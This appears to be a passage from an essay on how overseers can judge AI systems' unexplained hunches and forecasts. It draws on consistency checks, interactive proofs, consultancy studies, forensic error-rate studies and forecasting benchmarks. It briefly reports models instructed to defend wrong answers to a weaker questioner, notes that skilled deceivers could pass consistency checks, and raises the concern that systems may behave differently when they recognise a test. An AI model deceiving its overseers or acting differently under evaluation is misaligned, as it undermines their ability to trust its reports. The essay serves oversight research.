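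An overseer might not know what to believe even when an explanation is perfectly faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between how faithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was correct. Unfaithfulness at the final step did correlate with the model being less certain of its answer (0.33 to 0.80). The overseer can learn from a faithful explanation what the system relied on, but she still has to find out whether relying on it was sensible.

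### Changing the case to test the explanation

An overseer can test a system's stated reason without looking inside the system, by changing whatever the reason mentions and asking again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this test in *Would this change your answer?*. An AI agent looks for odd behaviour in a model, guesses the cause, and tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to see which ones stop it. Each investigation costs about one or two dollars.

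In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was explaining a short program with a function called randomNum. The function picks a whole number from 0 up to one less than its first input, then adds its second input, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts, typically as 2 to 9. The programmer had named the two inputs "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. Apparently Gemma had relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

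Such experiments may still be needed even with tools that read a model's internal activity. Karvonen and colleagues gave three of these tools to another AI model, Opus 4.8, and asked it to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better than when it had only the transcript. The tools often detected both the cause and the behaviour but almost never the connection between them. One tool describes internal activity in plain language, and its descriptions included the connection for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

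Training the models themselves worked better. After practising on the results of such experiments, models became better at predicting whether an edit would change their own behaviour, even for kinds of prompts they hadn't practised on. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results. Model size also seems to help. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own verdict on it would change, and larger models succeeded much more often.

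An overseer could use the same test on the forecast about the learning rate. She lowers the rate in the plan, leaves everything else alone, and gives the new plan to a fresh copy of the system. If the forecast doesn't change, the learning rate wasn't the reason for it, or had too little effect to matter. If it does change, she learns something about what the forecast depends on. But the forecast could still be wrong, just as Gemma's answer was wrong because it depended on the names of the inputs.

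### Answers that have to fit together

Changing the question can also expose mistakes directly, because some answers can't all be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed this for systems whose decisions people can't judge one at a time. A person who can't tell which side is winning a chess game can still see that two equivalent positions should get the same evaluation. The researchers found a chess engine that gave such positions opposite evaluations. GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would get better and then worse again, although a record can't get worse. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the criminal record.

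Probabilities are easy to check for consistency. Suppose a system gives an experiment a 60% chance of failing. The overseer asks a fresh copy for the chance that it will succeed, and the copy answers 55%. If the system accepts bets at its own odds, she can sell it a ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar if the experiment fails, and another for 55 cents that pays a dollar if it succeeds. She collects $1.15, pays out one dollar either way, and keeps 15 cents. She therefore knows, before anyone runs the experiment, that at least one of the two probabilities is wrong.

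Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten such rules. If F is the probability that the system gives, three of them are

F(P) + F(not P) = 1,

F(P) ≤ F(Q) whenever P implies Q,

F(P) × F(Q if P) = F(P and Q).

The last rule can catch errors that are hard to see. Suppose the system gives a pilot study a 50% chance of success and the main experiment an 80% chance if the pilot succeeds. Then the chance that both succeed must be 40%. If the system says 30%, the three numbers are inconsistent, even though each looks reasonable alone.

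Forecasts are never perfectly consistent, so the researchers needed a measure of how bad a mismatch is. They used the profit that a bettor could guarantee against a system that sets prices by a standard formula. If p is the probability of an event and q the probability of its opposite, this profit is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

If a system gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, the profit is about 0.01, the chosen threshold for failing the check. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also miss the required total of 100% by ten points, but the profit is then about 0.057. Ten points is a big disagreement near certainty, because the first answer puts the chance of the event not happening at 11% and the second puts it at 1%.

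Language models did badly on these checks. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the check on an event and its opposite for 58% of the questions from forecasting websites and 52% of those based on news articles. It failed more than half the time even when the second question only reworded the first. These results are for 2024 models, and newer ones may well be more consistent.

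Paleka and colleagues tested whether the more consistent models also forecast better. They compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, which is the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better on both measures.

| Check | Correlation with Brier score, website questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
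|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Reworded question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Pilot-and-experiment rule | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. The simplest check did not predict it well, and on news questions the forecasters that did worse on that check were, if anything, slightly more accurate. The researchers tested only a limited range of models, and part of the correlation arises because better models tend to be better at both passing the checks and forecasting accurately.

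Consistent forecasts can still be wrong. A system that answers 50% to everything passes the first two checks in the table. One system might give an experiment a 90% chance of failing and a 10% chance of succeeding, while another gives the reverse. Both are consistent, so an overseer can't use the rules to decide which to believe. The researchers also built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to fit some of the rules better. It became more consistent on those rules, but its accuracy and its consistency on other rules didn't reliably improve.

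If a system's answers contradict each other, they can't all be right, but the one the overseer cares about might still be. A system may be very good at sensing which plans will fail and poor at answering unusual questions about conditional probabilities, much as a good doctor may be bad at arithmetic. So a failed consistency check is a reason to trust the system less, but it usually doesn't refute the claim.

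The harder a check is to pass with a wrong claim, the more a pass supports the claim. An isolated forecast is easier to keep consistent than the lie about translation in Barnes's example. Questioning separate copies of a system prevents it from matching its earlier answers, but copies of one model share the same mistaken beliefs and will repeat them consistently.

### When passed checks add up

With consistency checks, the overseer has to guess how strongly each passed check supports the claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, describes a kind of questioning that lets her calculate this. It adapts the interactive proof from computer science, in which a weak verifier tests the claims of a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Here the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person who has limited time and makes mistakes.

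Each check needs a known limit, q, on the probability that a false claim passes it when the person carries it out correctly. This limit has to hold whatever the AI answers. If the person carries out the check correctly with a probability of at least c, the limit in practice becomes

r = 1 − c(1 − q).

The overseer starts with an evidence value of 1 and divides it by r after each pass. She rejects the claim after a single failure. She accepts it when the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest chance she will tolerate of accepting a false claim.

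Suppose that each check exposes a false claim at least half the time and she makes no mistakes. Then r is 1/2, and her evidence value goes from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. If she tolerates a 5% chance of error she needs a value of 20, so she accepts after the fifth pass. The probability that a false claim gets that far is at most

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%.

A check of this kind exists for multiplying square matrices, which are tables of numbers. To test whether an AI has multiplied two large matrices correctly, the overseer picks a random column of zeros and ones. She multiplies it by the AI's answer, and separately by one original matrix and then the other. If the AI's answer is wrong anywhere, at least half of all such columns will give two different results. In the paper's example, which assumes certain rates of human error, five checks accept a false claim at most 3.3% of the time and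 a true one at least 91% of the time.

The probability that a claim is false once it has passed depends on how likely the overseer thought it was beforehand, so it can differ from the 3%. If she thought the claim was as likely true as false, five passes reduce the probability that it's false to about 3%. If she gave it only a 10% chance of being true, there is still about a 22% chance that it's false, even if true claims always pass.

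More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail by accident, and weak checks have to be repeated many times. In another example from the paper, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser tests requirements at random. The organiser might check whether a speaker called Lee can attend both a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. If only one of 100 requirements fails, a random check has a 1% chance of finding it. With a 10% chance of human error on each check, the claim would have to pass 332 checks to reduce the risk of accepting a false claim to 5%. Checking all 100 requirements once would be much quicker.

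Now suppose the claim is just that an experiment will fail, because it resembles others that did. The overseer can ask what it resembles, which features matter and what could save it. A fluent system can answer all of these plausibly whether or not the experiment will fail, so the only limit she can justify for q is 1. Dividing by 1 leaves the evidence value unchanged, however many questions she asks. The paper treats questions that only ask for clarification the same way. They can help her decide what to check next, but they don't count as evidence.

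She can do better if the pattern has consequences she can look up. Suppose the system claims that all 400 archived runs with a certain setting broke down. She draws runs at random, with repeats allowed, and reads their logs. If at least half of the runs survived, each draw has at least an even chance of exposing the claim, so five draws give her a better than 95% chance. If only one survived, she would need about 1,200 draws to reach 95%, so she should read all 400 logs instead. Either method checks only the claim about the archive and leaves the claim about the new experiment untested.

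A forecast that the new experiment will fail may also include something that can be checked early. The system might add that the training error will shoot up within the first hour, which can be checked by running the experiment for just that hour. If only one in ten experiments that eventually succeed shows such a jump, a false forecast of failure passes this check 10% of the time, so a pass is fairly strong evidence. But the 10% figure has to come from past experiments, and it applies to the new one only if the new one is similar enough to them, whereas the limit for matrices follows from the mathematics and holds for every matrix. If the system predicts only eventual failure, the only decisive check is to run the whole experiment.

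The paper also reports simulations in which one AI model freely questioned another, with no guaranteed limits and no human involved. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Sonnet 4.6 on graduate-level science questions. The answers Haiku accepted without change were right 93.5% of the time, and the others were right 51.1% of the time. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 6.1% of cases, or 9.1% when they also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model.

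On a much harder set of questions, the same pair did no better than if Haiku had accepted answers at random. Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and 25.0% of the right ones. The paper suggests that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only the ones it partly understood. An overseer who questions a hunch may likewise lack the knowledge to check it.

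### People questioning a single adviser

In what researchers call consultancy, a judge hears only one AI adviser. In several of the experiments described earlier, that adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied a more realistic situation, in which the AI gives the answer it favours and people know that it is right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

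In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first guess, questioned a GPT-3.5 model for as long as they liked, and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's answer was right on exactly three of each person's four. The conversations raised people's accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% if they had accepted the model's answer every time.

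People could tell good answers from bad ones to some extent. On average, someone who began at 50% would have moved to about 82% confidence in the model's answer when it was right, and to about 69% when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people got the question right although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20, the model had switched to arguing for the correct answer. In 40, people had noticed contradictions in the model's replies, pieced the answer together from different replies, or both. This is an example of the consistency check, which the researchers warn would probably fail against a skilled deceiver, or against a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent with one another.

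Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both options before they began. This didn't detectably raise their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

People in the second study had much more time and better tools. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions on similar topics over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, along with its reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also got a list of questions from GPT-4 meant to help them check its answer.

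| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer and online research | about half of 106 | 74% |
| AI answer, AI's list of questions and online research | about half of 106 | 73% |
| Online research only | 10 | 73% |

The list of questions didn't help, perhaps because experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to be useful. The ten people without any AI did about as well as everyone else, and the best two of them scored higher than all 106 who had seen the AI's answers. With only ten people, that could be luck.

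More worryingly, people in both groups were more confident in the AI's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. The researchers attributed this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. One question asked for the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". In its answer, the AI explained several words, each of which a reader could look up. Someone who confirms that the first few words mean "at the funeral" may trust the whole answer more, although both translations begin with those words and the dispute is about a later one. The researchers offered the second batch of participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this didn't remove the effect.

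An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) had been more encouraging, since people who talked to a model beat both the model alone and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia's team thinks the participants may have done well largely by answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest, which works only while people know things the model doesn't.

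Neither of the 2025 studies included a group that saw the AI's answers without reasons, so they can't separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer. Other work suggests that explanations often increase agreement more than accuracy. Si and colleagues (2024) found that a language model's explanations helped people check facts faster but also led them to accept wrong answers that seemed convincing. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges agreed more with stronger advisers. Because the advisers so often defended wrong answers, the judges became less accurate as the advisers improved. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, especially when that was the AI.

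Fok and Weld (2024) offer a plausible reason for this pattern. They argue that an explanation improves people's decisions only if it makes the AI's answer easier to verify. The Lojban answer partly met that condition because a dictionary could settle what the disputed word meant. If a system supports a hunch with a story that nobody can check, the story doesn't help the overseer tell whether the hunch is right, though it may well make her more confident that it is.

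## Error rates and forecast records as grounds for trust

An overseer can test a system's skill without relying on its explanations. She gives it cases with known answers that are hidden from the system, requires a verdict on each, and counts the mistakes. Forensic scientists have argued for years about how to run such tests. Police have used fingerprints for over a century, but the examiners who compare them still rely on trained judgment rather than a rule that others could apply.

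### The black box in the examiner's head

In September 2016, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reported on the methods that examiners use to match fingerprints, bullets, hairs and other traces. Many of these methods are subjective, so examiners may differ in which features they look at, how they weigh them, and how much agreement they require before declaring a match. PCAST treated a subjective method as a "black box" inside the examiner's head. It held that, because nobody can inspect the steps, only a black-box study can establish that the method works. In such a study, many examiners judge many samples whose true source the researchers know.

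Many forensic scientists thought long experience should count as well. In an addendum, PCAST (2017) answered that experience helps an examiner apply a valid method properly but can never establish that the method is valid.

A record of real cases isn't much better, because usually nobody knows the right answers. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, because the FBI had made about 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. He assumed that every mistake had come to light. A company would make the same assumption if it counted only users' complaints as its AI system's errors. In hair comparison, DNA tests later revealed hidden mistakes, showing that 11% of the hairs FBI examiners had found indistinguishable in real cases came from different people.

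PCAST also set out what makes a black-box study trustworthy. The samples must resemble real cases, and the examiners must get no clues to the answers. The researchers should fix their plan in advance and have no stake in the result, and separate groups should reach similar results. Some firearms studies gave examiners a large clue, because the gun that had fired each bullet was always among the candidates, and these studies underestimated the rates of false matches and inconclusive answers by a factor of more than 100. Multiple-choice tests of AI systems can have the same weakness, since picking the best of four answers doesn't show that a system can detect when all four are wrong.

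The US Department of Justice later disputed the claim that error rates can come only from black-box studies. Many forensic organisations had already suggested to PCAST that they could validate a subjective method without such studies, but PCAST noted that none had identified another way. It is also hard to see how else to validate a neural network's judgement when no argument supports it.

### Two tests of fingerprint examiners

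*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) was the first large study of this kind. In it, 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Each pair had a print left unintentionally and a reference print taken under controlled conditions. In 520 pairs, both prints came from the same finger. To make the other 224 pairs difficult, the researchers searched an FBI database of about 580 million fingers for close lookalikes.

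The fingerprint examiners declared 6 false matches in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, or about 0.1%. They made errors much more often when the prints came from the same finger, wrongly ruling out 7.5% of those pairs.

The study also looked at how often a second examiner would catch the first one's mistakes. No two examiners made the same false match, so a second examiner who didn't know the first one's answer would probably have caught all six. Wrong exclusions were harder to catch. If examiners made these mistakes independently, two of them would both rule out a true match about 0.56% of the time (7.5% × 7.5%). The researchers estimated 0.85%, because some pairs misled many examiners, which is a milder form of Goldman's problem of the disciples.

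Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, using a larger FBI database that returns closer lookalikes. Each of 156 examiners received 20 pairs from the same finger and 80 from different fingers. To and Cuellar (2026) note in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that nobody told the examiners this proportion, so they couldn't adjust their answers to fit it.

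| Examiner's answer | Same finger | Different fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| No match | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Print unusable | 15.8% | 17.2% |

The 4.2% rate includes unusable prints in the total, and without them it is about 5%. The two studies also used different prints, so a rate below 7.5% does not by itself show an improvement.

One participant made most of the false matches, so the 0.2% average describes neither that person nor the large majority who made none. An overseer of AI should therefore test the particular system she means to use. An average across language models could hide one very bad system or make a very good one look ordinary. She can also give one system thousands of cases, which would tire a person.

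### When the examiner declines to answer

Both tables of results and error rates depend on what researchers do with "inconclusive", and in firearms studies the choice changes almost everything. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, had 173 examiners compare fired bullets and cartridge cases. For bullets from different guns, the examiners made 20 false matches and 961 correct eliminations, and gave 1,861 inconclusive answers. These counts are consistent with four very different false-positive rates:

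| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 / 2,842 | 0.7% |
| Left out | 20 / 981 | 2.0% |
| Half wrong | 950.5 / 2,842 | 33% |
| Wrong | 1,881 / 2,842 | 66% |

Monson and colleagues counted inconclusive answers as correct. PCAST wanted to leave them out, because the evidence against a defendant usually comes from definite answers. In its report, PCAST gives the hypothetical example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false matches in 1,000 tests. Including the inconclusive answers would give a false-positive rate of 1%, although every definite answer was wrong. CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, rejects leaving them out in its summary. It recommends counting them as correct when measuring how well individual examiners perform, and as wrong when measuring how well the whole process works.

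An overseer who wants to know how far to trust a definite verdict should probably follow PCAST and use the 2.0% error rate. She also needs to know that the examiners gave definite verdicts on only about a third of these bullets. A system that answers only easy questions can have a very low error rate and still be little help with hard ones.

Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, ask instead where the inconclusive answers come from. Suppose eight examiners judge four items and a quarter of all answers are inconclusive. Perhaps two examiners answered "inconclusive" every time and the other six never did, in which case the examiners are responsible. Or perhaps all eight gave that answer on the same item, which suggests that the item contains too little information. Luby and Kadane would attribute to the examiners the share

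examiner variance / (examiner variance + item variance),

which is 1 in the first situation and 0 in the other. In the bullet study, some examiners never answered "inconclusive" and others did so more than 90% of the time. Part of that difference may come from laboratory rules, since 7% of the examiners worked under policies that let them decline to eliminate a gun on the basis of fine marks alone.

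Examiners may also answer differently when they know they are being tested. In 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center began slipping mock cases into its firearms examiners' ordinary work. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) reports that examiners won a gift card for spotting a test and paid the director a dollar for wrongly suspecting a real case. One examiner recognised a test because the gun smelled too old. Nicholas Scurich and colleagues reported in 2025 that examiners who had recognised a test were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive". This figure is weak evidence, because only three of 11 examiners had spotted the tests and the journal has opened an investigation after complaints about the paper. Overseers should still make an AI system's tests look like its real work, because a system that can tell them apart may behave differently in each.

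The statistician Maria Cuellar and her colleagues go much further in criticising the firearms studies. In *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024), they review 28 studies and conclude that all have flaws serious enough to make them invalid and that examiners' error rates remain unknown. They object to how researchers designed and analysed the tests, and they call for better ones.

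### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose a system makes no mistakes in n independent tests. Its true error rate, p, may still be above zero, because a system that errs occasionally can get through a short test by luck. The chance of that is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

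p ≈ 3/n.

A hundred clean tests therefore support the claim that the error rate is below 3%, and 300 support a bound of 1%. With only ten clean tests the approximation is too rough, and the exact bound is 26%. One mistake raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so 300 tests with a single error support only a bound of 1.6%. If one error in a million would be too many, the overseer needs about three million clean tests, so this method suits ordinary mistakes better than rare disasters.

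The test questions have to be independent. If 300 questions are made from ten problems, each worded 30 ways, a system that happens to be able to solve those ten will pass them all, and the overseer will learn little more than she would from ten questions.

She also needs to know about any tests she wasn't shown. A system with a true error rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of making no mistakes in 300 cases. If a company tests 20 such systems, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will make no mistakes. The company could then truthfully advertise that system's perfect record, but the 1% bound would mean very little.

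### Why a good test can produce mostly false alarms

An error rate doesn't tell the overseer how likely a particular claim is to be true. Suppose an AI system reads proposals for new drugs and picks out those that will work. It recognises 95% of the drugs that work, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly approves 5% of those that don't. If 1% of 10,000 proposed drugs work, the results are:

- 100 drugs work, and the system approves 95 of them;
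- 9,900 drugs don't work, and the system approves 495 of them.

So it approves 590 drugs, of which 95 work. The probability that an approved drug works is 95/590, or about 16%.

If half of the proposed drugs worked, the same system's approval would be right 95% of the time, though only the mix of cases would have changed. The mix matters for fingerprints too. If only 1 candidate in 100 in a database search were the true source, then at the 2025 study's rates, examiners making 10,000 comparisons would declare about 63 true matches and 20 false ones. Nearly a quarter of their matches would be wrong, even with a false-positive rate of only 0.2%.

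A second system can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, but a copy of the first would add nothing. If an independent system with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate also approved the drug, the probability that the drug works would rise from 16% to about 78%.

Base rates can also make a useless system look skilled. In the earlier example, 370 of 400 experiments with a certain setting broke down. A system that always predicts failure would be right in 92.5% of those cases without reading any of the plans. The overseer should compare any success rate with what the simplest sensible rule would achieve on the same cases.

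### Scoring probabilities

A careful forecaster gives a probability that an experiment will fail instead of just saying that it will. No single outcome can show that a forecast of 70% was wrong, so the overseer has to look at many forecasts together. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time.

Calibration alone is easy to get. Suppose 50 of 100 experiments fail, and three forecasters give these probabilities of failure:

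| Forecaster | Group 1: 35 of 50 fail | Group 2: 15 of 50 fail | Well calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | yes | 0.25 |
| B | 70% | 30% | yes | 0.21 |
| C | 100% | 0% | no | 0.30 |

Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help the overseer decide which experiments to cancel. Forecaster B can tell the groups of experiments apart, which improves its Brier score, the average squared error of its forecasts (lower is better). B's score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Forecaster C divides the experiments exactly as B does and is also right 70% of the time, but claims to be certain. Its score is therefore 0.30, which is worse than A's, even though A can't tell the groups apart.

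The score also gives a forecaster no reason to exaggerate. If an event's true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can make the first part zero only by saying p. The second part comes from uncertainty that remains even if p is known exactly, and only better information about each case can reduce it. So Brier scores from easy and hard question sets aren't comparable, and a system that scores 0.05 may be less skilled than one that scores 0.20.

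### Weather forecasts without physics

Weather forecasters have tested unexplained predictions this way on a large scale. Conventional models use the laws of physics, with many approximations, to calculate how the current state of the atmosphere will change. AI models learn from records of past weather how one state tends to follow another. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. AI models now rival or beat conventional ones on many measures.

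Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that by September 2026, Google DeepMind's model had predicted hurricane tracks in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific more accurately than any other publicly available model that year. It had also beaten the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. The figures came from a former branch chief at the center rather than from Google DeepMind.

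*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October the model correctly predicted from the outset that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle. Conventional models first predicted landfall in southeastern Louisiana. One storm is weak evidence, and even a whole season provides fewer independent tests than the number of forecasts suggests, because successive forecasts of the same storm tend to share errors. But this was the model's second very good season in a row.

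The National Hurricane Center began using the model in its official forecasts in 2025. The center's forecasters can't derive the model's tracks from physics, but they can compare each track with the storm's actual path a few days later. AI weather models still rely partly on physics, because they mostly learn from reconstructions of past weather that scientists produce with a physics-based model, and they start each forecast from an analysis produced in the same way.

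### Forecasting events

Forecasts of world events are harder to test than forecasts of storms, because the questions differ so much from one another. The standard comparison is with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests both people and AI systems on events that haven't happened yet, so no system can have seen the answers. In the institute's earlier comparison, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model tested, GPT-4.5, had 0.101 (lower is better). The institute projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026.

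Parity came slightly sooner. In July 2026 the institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has had to extrapolate since. Those forecasters also worked largely alone, although teams do better. The institute acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

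Another objection is that forecasters may be copying. On the market questions, they can see the current market price, which already combines many people's judgments. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August with those prices. Of the forecasters with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons. The correction is needed because, if none of the 527 had any edge, about 26 would still pass a 5% significance test by luck. The superforecasters didn't reliably beat the price either.

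So the market half of the test mostly measures how well a forecaster uses someone else's good estimate. That is fine for many purposes, but if an overseer asks whether an unpublished experiment will fail, the system has no market price to copy, and a record built on copying gives her little reason to believe its answer.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, collects new forecasts from its professional forecasters each season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots, also combined as a team, by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still did better than every bot. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) judges language models to be close to the best human forecasters,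 having thought a year earlier that they couldn't compete. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus results support the same conclusion.

Comparisons like these need many questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation that a forecaster whose probabilities contain a lot of random noise would beat a perfect forecaster in 24% of 50-question tournaments. A short winning record is therefore poor evidence of superior skill, and a "statistically indistinguishable" result may mean only that the test was too small to find a difference.

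### Forecasting the results of research

Predictions about unpublished research are closest to the hunch that an experiment will fail. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, the 2025 paper mentioned at the start, tested a trained language model on pairs of research ideas. On ideas about language processing, the model picked the one that had worked better 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for human experts, which is about chance. The model was right on 77% of all the published pairs in the test, but its accuracy on unpublished ideas was 63.6%.

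An overseer whose question is about unpublished work should rely on the 63.6% figure. The model may have scored lower on the unpublished ideas because they were harder, rather than because the published ones contained clues, but either explanation is a reason not to expect 77%. A score of 63.6% shows real skill, but not enough to justify cancelling an expensive experiment on the model's prediction alone. It could still be useful for deciding which of 50 cheap experiments to run first. Models have improved a good deal since then, and Opus 5.5's success at choosing experiments in *TasteVal* suggests that newer systems would do better.

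Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments on Americans, such as how much a message would change people's opinions. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, and 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished when its training data ended, so it can't have memorized those results. The high correlation shows that GPT-4 could tell large effects from small ones, but not that it got their sizes right, because doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged.

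### When intuition deserves trust

Why should a hunch about a hurricane be so much better than a hunch about a stock? The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein gave an influential answer in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They came to the question from opposite sides. Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often excellent, while Kahneman had spent decades documenting how intuition goes wrong. They found that they agreed on two conditions:

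- The environment must be regular enough that the cues a person can observe are reliably related to what happens later.
- The person must have had the chance to learn those relations, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't say how. When researchers questioned them in detail about particular cases, the nurses identified cues that were not yet in the medical literature. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't meet the first condition, so decades of practice may give them confidence without skill. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is generally a poor guide, because it depends largely on how coherent a story seems.

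Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who believed he could predict which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions kept coming true because he was infecting them. An AI system could build up the same kind of record if its forecasts affect the outcome. For example, if a laboratory gives less time and money to projects that the system expects to fail, more of them will fail.

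Fingerprint examiners seem to get very little feedback on their casework. In the 2011 study, 85% of them wrongly ruled out at least one true match, yet 65% said they weren't aware of having made that mistake since their training. Their skill probably comes more from practice on prints with known sources than from years of casework.

The conditions need some adjustment for AI. A person has to wait for feedback, but an AI system can learn in a few weeks from recorded outcomes that took decades to arrive. The speed of feedback therefore matters less, and the quality of the records matters more. A system that learns about experiments from published papers, for example, misses failures that researchers never wrote up. Kahneman and Klein also noted that statistical methods can exploit regularities too weak for people to learn, so an AI system may have real skill where no human expert does, though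 not where there are no regularities to learn.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The conditions describe how a skill can arise, but the overseer also needs outcomes to check whether it has. The eight research problems in *TasteVal* produce outcomes quickly. But suppose a system predicts that a new training method will keep AI systems honest for ten years. A record of 300 such predictions would take at least ten years to collect, and by then developers would have long since replaced the system that made them.

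One way around the delay is to test an AI system on past events. Good Judgment describes how the *Financial Times* did this with interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve, taking care that the system couldn't already know the outcomes. The system did about as well as the market. For ten-year predictions, though, a fair test would need a system whose training data ended ten years ago, and its success might be little evidence of how well today's systems predict.

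The overseer can also score the system's forecasts of earlier steps toward the distant event, such as whether the training method still works after six months. This helps only if skill at short-term forecasts predicts skill at long-term ones. Kahneman and Klein warn against assuming this, because professionals are often expert at some of their tasks but not at others that look similar.

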